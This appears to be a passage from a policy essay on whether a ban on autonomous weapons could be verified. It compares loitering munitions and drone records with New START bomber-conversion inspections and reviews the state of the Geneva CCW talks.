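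A Harop also flies to its search area by itself. Once it arrives, an operator watches its video, selects a target and starts the attack over a two-way data link with a range of about 200 kilometres. One operator can monitor several Harops and choose one for the attack.

The current version of the Harpy has the same outline from above as the Harop, so a planform measurement like the one in START I would not distinguish the autonomous Harpy from the human-operated Harop. The Aviationist reports that the two munitions also share launch canisters and a ground control shelter. According to IAI (2017), an operator controls the Harop in real time from this shelter. But a Harpy unit may have the same shelter, so its presence at a launch site is not evidence that a person will choose the targets.

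The best physical clue is the seeker, the sensor that finds the target. The Harpy has an anti-radiation seeker, which detects radar transmissions, and the Harop has a daylight and infrared camera. An inspector could probably tell them apart up close. The trade website Airforce Technology also lists an anti-radar homing system for the Harop, but IAI's brochure, probably the better source, lists only the camera.

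For these two products, the seeker is a fairly good guide to who or what selects the target, but it need not be. A designer could require an operator to approve each radar that an anti-radiation seeker finds, or write software that selects targets from the camera's images. The seeker determines what kinds of target the weapon can find, and the weapon's maker decides separately whether a person has to approve the attack.

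A munition's appearance may not reveal whether it operates autonomously. IAI's Mini Harpy weighs 50 kilograms, has a 7-kilogram warhead and carries both an anti-radiation seeker and an electro-optical one. IAI offers it with either a man in the loop or fully autonomous operation "as an option". Two customers could therefore own munitions that look the same, with only one customer keeping a human in the loop.

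| | Harpy | Harop | Mini Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | Anti-radiation | Daylight and infrared camera | Both |
| What selects the target | The weapon's software | An operator | Either |
| Launched from | Canister | Canister | Canister |

In 2022, The Aviationist reported that the Mini Harpy could choose targets autonomously only when using its anti-radiation seeker, and that an operator had to choose any target that was not transmitting. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets of all types. This may be loose advertising language, or IAI may have extended the autonomous mode to targets that only the camera can find. An observer could not tell which by looking at the munition, because it already had the camera in 2022.

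### Changing the mode or the software

Some weapons can switch between human and automatic control in the field. Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects ships from missiles at close range. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets. In manual mode the computer still identifies a threat and recommends firing, but a sailor at a control panel fires the gun.

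Patriot, an American air defence missile system, also has two modes, semi-automatic and automatic. In an account published by CNAS (2017), a psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s considered it "very much an operator-in-the-loop system" in semi-automatic mode and considered automatic mode a significant jump in capability.

The launchers, radars and control panels are the same in autonomous and human-operated modes, and the crew may be too. Mechanics have to work on a converted B-52H to return it to a nuclear role, but a Phalanx crew can switch modes by changing a setting. An inspector could record that the gun has an automatic mode, but could not determine which mode the crew would use after the inspection.

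Supporters of a ban generally want an exception for such defences, so this matters less for a treaty. Gubrud and Altmann would allow them under human supervision if a missile or shell might arrive too quickly for a person to respond. An attack drone with the same choice of modes would be a much greater problem, since it could search for targets over a wide area.

The US Air Force is designing its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters, to accept autonomy software from more than one company. A common interface is meant to let the Air Force swap programs without redesigning the airframe. It could therefore replace software that waits for permission to fire with software that does not, and the aircraft would look the same in photographs.

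### Attack drones in Ukraine and Libya

Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn. Many of the small attack drones are radio-controlled and so vulnerable to jamming. Both sides have also used fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot affect, and machine-vision software, which recognises or follows objects in a camera's images.

In a common arrangement, the operator picks a target on a screen and machine-vision software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight, even if the radio link fails. This is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because a person selected the target. But a program that picked targets by itself could use the same camera, computer and motors.

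Observers can often recognise a fibre-optic drone by its spool or by the cable it leaves behind. Telling a radio-controlled drone from one with machine vision is much harder, since both need a camera and usually an antenna. Someone who opened them up might find an extra computer in the machine-vision drone, but this would only establish that the drone could process images, not whether its software followed a target that a person had chosen or chose one itself.

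Determining whether a drone attacked autonomously would depend on its code and flight records. Investigators have plenty of drones to study because so many crash or are shot down. Kallenborn says they may recover evidence such as flight logs, altitude data, images and video. A log that recorded an operator's command just before the attack would be good evidence of human control, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence of autonomy, since the log might be incomplete. Military drones may also have encryption or a self-destruct function, and an attack drone that reaches its target usually destroys much of the evidence.

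An incident in Libya shows how hard it is to establish even past use of autonomous weapons. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Kallenborn treats this as an alleged autonomous attack. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. Nobody disputed the type of drone, but knowing the type was not enough to establish who or what had chosen the targets. Three years later Altmann wrote only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023.

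### The dispute over verification

Most writers on verifying autonomy from the outside doubt it is possible. Altmann and Sauer argue that the difference between an autonomous weapon and a human-operated one could be "little more than a checkbox" on an operator's screen. They conclude that any existing hardware-based method, including counting weapons and measuring their features, is useless here. CNAS similarly observes that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one of the same type.

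Inspecting the software would be more direct, but Altmann and Sauer think no government would allow it. A government that did could reinstall the autonomous version within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Altmann therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also found arms control for weapons with AI "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for technical means of verification.

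Treaty inspectors could tell from the outside that a B-52 was a military aircraft. *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for the study of air power, argues that an uncrewed system's outside appearance may not show even whether it is military or civilian, and that in some cases only its use will make this certain.

Kallenborn agrees that typical verification methods would be very difficult, but is more hopeful about combining partial evidence. An investigator might have intercepted orders, a captured drone with no receiver, and observations of an attack too fast for human operators. Each piece could have another explanation, but it would be much harder to explain away all of them together.

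Gubrud and Altmann also expected that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive trials under its own control, and that a large programme of such trials would be hard to hide. This is plausible for a new kind of swarm, but less so for a modest change to an existing drone. Armed forces may test legal weapons that find and track targets up to the point where an operator gives permission, and outsiders might see little difference between those trials and fully autonomous ones. A government could also do some of the testing in simulation.

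Much of the disagreement is about what the evidence has to establish. Altmann and Sauer reject hardware as a way to verify what a weapon can do, which is what a FROD is meant to show. Kallenborn is mostly interested in what a weapon did in a particular attack, which reaction times and flight logs can help establish. Like the START II rules on where bombers were based and how their crews trained, reaction times and flight logs are evidence about use. Even if they show that a weapon always waited for an operator in the past, it may now be able to attack without one.

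### Missing parts and shared parts

Hardware can still provide some evidence. Suppose that a drone's camera is connected only to a transmitter that sends video to the operator, and that the computer steering the drone never receives the picture. If the drone has no other sensor for finding targets, it cannot select one by itself, whatever software is installed. An inspector who was allowed to open the drone and trace the wiring could confirm this without reading any code.

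This resembles the missing connectors on the B-1B and the B-52H. In all three cases, the weapon lacks a connection that the mission requires, and only someone who can look inside will find the difference. All three also share the weakness that a mechanic could restore the connection. For a small drone, this might mean adding a cable and a circuit board, which would be far easier than refitting a bomber.

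The comparison does not hold for more advanced remote-controlled weapons. A bomber without its nuclear connectors could still fly conventional missions, but a Harop without its camera would be useless to its operator. Removing its computer would stop it from flying to its search area, and probably from following a target that the operator had selected. Autonomous attack uses the same parts as navigation and remote control, so an owner could not remove those parts without also impairing these other functions.

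The bomber treaties were also easier to verify because the fleets were small and changed slowly. If Russian inspectors had examined half the converted bombers in one month and found them all properly converted, they could have been fairly confident about the whole fleet for some time. Inspectors who examined half of a drone force could not be as confident, because its owner could send new software to all the drones the next day.

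## Whether a visible difference could be built into autonomous weapons

The US Air Force added fairings to the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, and it welded sleeves into the B-1B's pylon attachments. Governments could try something similar with autonomous weapons by agreeing to add or remove hardware so that a munition cannot attack without a human operator.

A useful difference would have to be functional. The owner could easily paint a ring around every loitering munition that needs an operator, and any munition without a ring would count as autonomous, but the paint would not affect how the munition attacks. Only inspectors could check the difference, because satellites cannot see a munition stored in a canister in a warehouse.

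Software leaves little physical evidence for inspectors to examine. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors at a data centre "would find no physical traces" separating permitted from prohibited computations, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Inspectors examining a munition's flight computer would likewise find no physical traces of which kind it had run.

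### A munition converted under New START's rules

Suppose a country owns 10,000 loitering munitions of one type. Each has a camera, a flight computer, a data link to an operator, and a separate processor that recognises vehicles in the camera's images. Each munition can attack with or without the operator. The country declares that the whole type will be human-operated only, and agrees with a rival to follow New START's steps for converting a bomber.

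Technicians remove the recognition processor from each munition and fit a small circuit on the line between the flight computer and the warhead's fuze. The warhead cannot detonate until this circuit receives a signal from the operator's console.

The owner first lists the munitions in a shared database, with a serial number and storage site for each. The rival gets the list and some photographs, but has to trust that the list is complete. Satellites could count bombers at their bases, but 2,000 undeclared munitions would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

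When the work begins, the owner notifies the rival and describes the procedure. If the rival has questions, the owner answers them in a joint commission with drawings and photographs. A wiring diagram might show that the only route to the fuze runs through the new circuit. At this stage the rival has to trust that the munitions match the diagram.

The owner would then exhibit the first converted munition, with its case open and a lamp in place of the detonator. Inspectors would see an empty slot where the processor had been. They could have the flight computer send a detonation command while the console sent no signal, and check that the lamp stayed off. They could then have the operator send the signal and see the lamp light. This would be better evidence than a missing switch in a B-52H, because inspectors could watch the new part work.

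However, the test shows only how the circuit responds to the signals inspectors try. A dishonest maker could design it to close when the flight computer sends a secret 128-bit number. Inspectors who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. They would also have to trust that no second wire reached the fuze, perhaps disguised as part of the power supply.

A simpler circuit would leave fewer places to hide such a trick, but it would be easier to fool. If any pulse of the right length closed the circuit, software in the flight computer could imitate the operator. To prevent this, the console has to sign its signal with a secret key and the circuit has to check the signature, which requires a chip too complex to inspect by eye. The best compromise is probably to let inspectors choose a few finished circuits at random and take them home to dismantle.

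After the exhibition, the two sides would record the distinguishing features: the empty slot, the position and markings of the circuit, and the painted ring. Inspectors would later check other munitions for the same features. They would have to trust that a circuit matching the recorded one in appearance also worked the same way. New START gave an owner five days to report a change in a bomber's distinguishing features, and the same rule could cover a redesigned circuit.

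New START also required each converted bomber to stay at a viewing site for 30 days. Munitions could similarly be held in batches of several hundred while inspectors chose some to open and test. Under START I, inspectors had no right to examine parts of a bomber's interior "not related to specified distinguishing features", according to the US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 4 to the Inspection Protocol*. That limit would be hard to apply to a munition, because an inspector would have to examine everything near the fuze, including the seeker and the computer, to rule out a second route to it.

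The munitions then go back to their units. Until the next inspection, the rival has to trust that nobody has opened them.

Even if the circuit works perfectly and nobody tampers with it, it proves only that a signal came from a console. An operator might have studied the picture and pressed a button, or a computer beside the console might have sent the signal automatically. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command.

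### Comparing the modifications

The hypothetical conversion combines two modifications with a painted mark, but there are other options. The table compares six. The published proposals do not include the time or cost of undoing them, so the last column is a rough estimate based on the work involved.

| Modification | Maturity | Secrets exposed | Time and cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition processor | Many remote-controlled drones already lack one | Internal layout | Under an hour and the price of a circuit board, if the slot remains |
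| Firing circuit that needs an operator's signal | The parts exist, but no arms treaty is known to have required one | Fuze wiring and the form of the signal | About an hour and some wire |
| Firmware that nobody can rewrite | Common in commercial chips | Little to confirm the lock, but the program itself to confirm what it does | An hour or so and a new chip |
| Tamper-evident seals | Long used by nuclear inspectors | Almost none | Minutes, at almost no cost |
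| Sealed records of each engagement | The software exists, but the full system needs development and testing | Video and data from the attacks under investigation | Immediate and free, since the owner can stop recording |
| Cryptographic proof of the loaded software | Routine on phones and servers, speculative in weapons | A short code, and perhaps the software behind it | An hour or so and a substitute chip |

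Leaving out the processor would not stop the flight computer from running a crude recognition program, and it might keep the munition from following a target the operator had chosen. This modification therefore suits munitions that an operator steers all the way to the target.

The firing circuit is more closely tied to human control, but its value depends on when it accepts an operator's signal. If the operator could send the signal before launch, the munition could then find its own target. To prevent this, the circuit could send the console a new random number during each attack and accept only a signed reply to that number, so a reply recorded on an earlier flight would not work.

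The designers would also have to decide how long a reply remains valid. A munition flying at 50 metres a second covers 500 metres in ten seconds and 15 kilometres in five minutes. A ten-second limit would require the operator to be in contact almost until impact, while a five-minute limit would give the software time to choose a different target.

The short limit would be a real military disadvantage. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that autonomous weapons can in theory operate where the signal between user and weapon is lost. An owner whose enemy was jamming its data links would have a strong reason to bypass the circuit, and would need only a technician and a piece of wire for each munition.

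Firmware is the basic software stored in a device's chips. A manufacturer can store it in memory that is physically impossible to rewrite, so the owner cannot send new instructions to every munition overnight. But the owner also cannot correct faults or respond to a new form of jamming. It would be more practical to lock only the small program that controls the firing circuit and leave the navigation software open to updates. Undoing this would require replacing a chip in each munition.

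A tamper-evident seal lets an inspector see whether someone has opened the case, though it does not prevent them from opening it. It would work well with the firing circuit or the locked firmware, since both are easy to bypass once the case is open. Seals are useful only while inspectors keep coming back. Russian and American inspections of bombers stopped in 2020, so neither side could have checked the other's seals after that.

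### Proving which software is loaded

Cryptographic proof would let an inspector check the software without opening the munition. The method relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

The inspector sends the munition a random number. A chip inside calculates the hash of the loaded software, combines it with the random number and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the munition from reusing an old response. If the hash matches the one recorded at the exhibition, and the chip has not been built or altered to give false results, the munition has the same software as the exhibited one.

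The inspector still needs to know that the exhibited software waits for an operator. If a neural network makes the decision, showing the other side the code might not settle the question. Methods for interpreting neural networks are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A separate, conventional program that only decides whether to pass on a command to fire would be much easier to examine.

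Most recent work on proofs of this kind concerns data centres. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes designs for devices that would check how an AI chip is used. The designs include a "guarantee processor", a secure enclosure, and hardware that engineers could add to existing chips.

A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers putting these devices in drones so that states could prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop, and calls this "still quite speculative". It distinguishes between a device that only reports on the software and one that also enforces a rule. With a reporting device, the owner could stop the reports and break its commitment at any moment, although the other side could then do the same. An enforcing device would block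 prohibited software from running.

Enforcement depends on the device staying in the weapon, so it may be weaker than it sounds. The paper leaves open how to prevent an owner from swapping in an unrestricted chip when a war begins. It also raises the question of how another state could check the installation without learning too much about the rest of the weapon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise describes this check as difficult. Russian inspectors had much the same difficulty with the B-52H.

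A proof from one chip also cannot rule out a second computer hidden elsewhere in the munition. Inspectors would have to open at least some munitions to look for one, so the cryptography would reduce the number of physical inspections but could not replace them.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks after they happen, because an owner can easily change a weapon after an inspection. Under their 2013 plan, an operator would have to select each target and start each attack, and the owner would have to keep a record of the attack.

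The record would include the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It would also identify the operator and the responsible commander, who would each hold a physical key needed to use the weapon. The owner would keep the record. A "glass box" on the console, a device whose hardware and software are open to everyone, would store only a hash of the record and the time of the command. An international organisation would collect the hashes during inspections.

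A second glass box on the weapon would log the time of firing. A command logged by the console at 14:03:07 could have caused a shot at 14:03:09, but not a shot fired before the command. Immediately after the attack, the console would send its hash to the weapon's box to show that the two had been in contact.

This does not work for a loitering munition, which destroys itself and its glass box. Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station store both hashes. But all the evidence then comes from equipment the owner controls. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work.

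Months later, but probably within about a year, the organisation could ask for the original records of particular attacks, some chosen at random and others because something looked suspicious. If a record's hash matched the one the organisation had already collected, nobody had altered the record in the meantime. The delay is meant to protect military secrets, since old video is less useful to an enemy.

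A matching hash does not prove that the original record was true. A government could seat someone at a console to press buttons while software chose the targets. It could also use weapons without glass boxes, leaving investigators with no record of those attacks except reports from victims or other witnesses. Altmann says researchers still need to systematically study the possibilities for cheating.

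Still, the scheme would make cheating laborious. A government would have to fake a convincing record at the time of every autonomous attack, because it could not forge records after learning which attacks the organisation had asked about. It would also need the cooperation of operators who might later talk. The scheme is therefore probably better at exposing regular use of autonomous attacks than a single one.

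Altmann considers the extra cost negligible, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks and the necessary software is widely used. This is convincing for large drones but less so for the cheapest ones, since a $50 device would add 10% to the price of a $500 drone.

### Thousands of munitions instead of dozens of bombers

The United States converted 41 B-52Hs, whereas Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones. The larger number makes verification harder, but not mainly because inspectors would have to examine a large share of the drones.

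Suppose that the owner of the 10,000 munitions secretly leaves 1,000 unconverted. If inspectors open 29 at random, the chance that they miss all of the unconverted ones is about

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047,

or just under 5 per cent. New START's yearly quota for operating bases, ten inspections of up to three bombers each, would cover 30 munitions. If the owner left only 100 unconverted, inspectors would have to open almost 300 to have the same chance of finding one. That is a lot of work, but 100 loitering munitions also matter much less than 1,000.

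The calculation is valid only if every munition is on the list. Opening 29 declared munitions, or even all 10,000, would not reveal another 5,000 in an undeclared warehouse. A government would struggle to hide an extra fleet of bombers because they need long runways and regular flights, whereas a munition can stay in its canister until its owner uses it.

Inspectors would therefore have to monitor factories as well as storage sites. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, call for routine inspections wherever armed forces and companies develop, test, make, store or use remote-controlled weapons. They expect national intelligence to detect any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat. That seems reasonable for a large, distinctive weapon with its own production line, but much less so for small drones, which small workshops can assemble from commercial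 parts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also raises the possibility that owners could convert civilian drones for military use.

The list would also go out of date quickly. An air force keeps a bomber for decades, but an army at war might use up thousands of munitions in a month and replace them with a new version. Each new version would need its own exhibition, and many might be obsolete before inspectors had seen them.

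Large numbers do help verification in one way, because physical changes take time to undo. If a technician needs an hour to bypass the firing circuit in each munition, 100 technicians would need 100 hours to restore all 10,000, or about two and a half working weeks. If the conversion were only a change to software, the owner might restore them all overnight. Two and a half weeks would give the rival some warning if it noticed the work, although the owner could start with the munitions it wanted to use first.

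The cost of reversing the change would be a weaker restraint than it is for bombers. The US Air Force estimated that reconverting 30 B-52Hs would cost $4.5 million. Spread across all 10,000 munitions, that is $450 each, which is probably more than enough to bypass a circuit.

### Verification in the Geneva talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a draft that its chair had suggested. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

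The convention's members were next due to meet at a conference from 16 to 20 November. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

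The conference agreed that the experts would spend another two years, until 2028, drawing up rules, but governments did not agree to negotiate a new protocol. They left it to the experts to recommend whether the rules will be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Altmann remarked in 2024 that verification did not yet play a prominent role in the debate about a ban on autonomous weapons, unlike in earlier arms control. The December 2025 version of the experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not provide for inspections, exchanges of data on weapons, or an international body to check compliance.

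Instead, each government would check itself. Under the draft, a government should review the legality of its own weapons, and review them again if it makes changes that significantly affect how they identify, select or engage targets. The repeat review is the draft's closest equivalent to New START's rule on notifying a conversion, but the government does not have to tell anyone else about the change. The government also investigates its own incidents. The draft encourages governments to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

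The draft also does not require weapons to be human-operated. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", and permits such weapons if their use complies with the laws of war. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which a government could provide by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A munition could meet these terms without an operator's signal, so a firing circuit that needed one would be evidence of something the draft does not require.

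Some governments oppose tighter rules. In September, Türkiye said that references to control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control", according to a UN transcript, and it opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants tighter rules, and the main additions it recommended before the final session were a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction to targets that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). Both additions concern what the weapons may attack, not how compliance would be verified.

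Rules can work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that governments regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, neither of which has measures to check compliance. But armies can achieve most of what those weapons offer by other means. Autonomous weapons might give a large advantage against an enemy that jams radio links. Gubrud and Altmann also see a significant risk that governments would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons they had declared human-operated.

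The experts could still add verification before 2028, but under the consensus rule any one government could block it. Altmann suggests starting without a treaty, with governments voluntarily keeping sealed records and a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. Researchers could first test the glass boxes in simulations. Governments could then test real hardware together, as Britain and Norway did when studying how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads.
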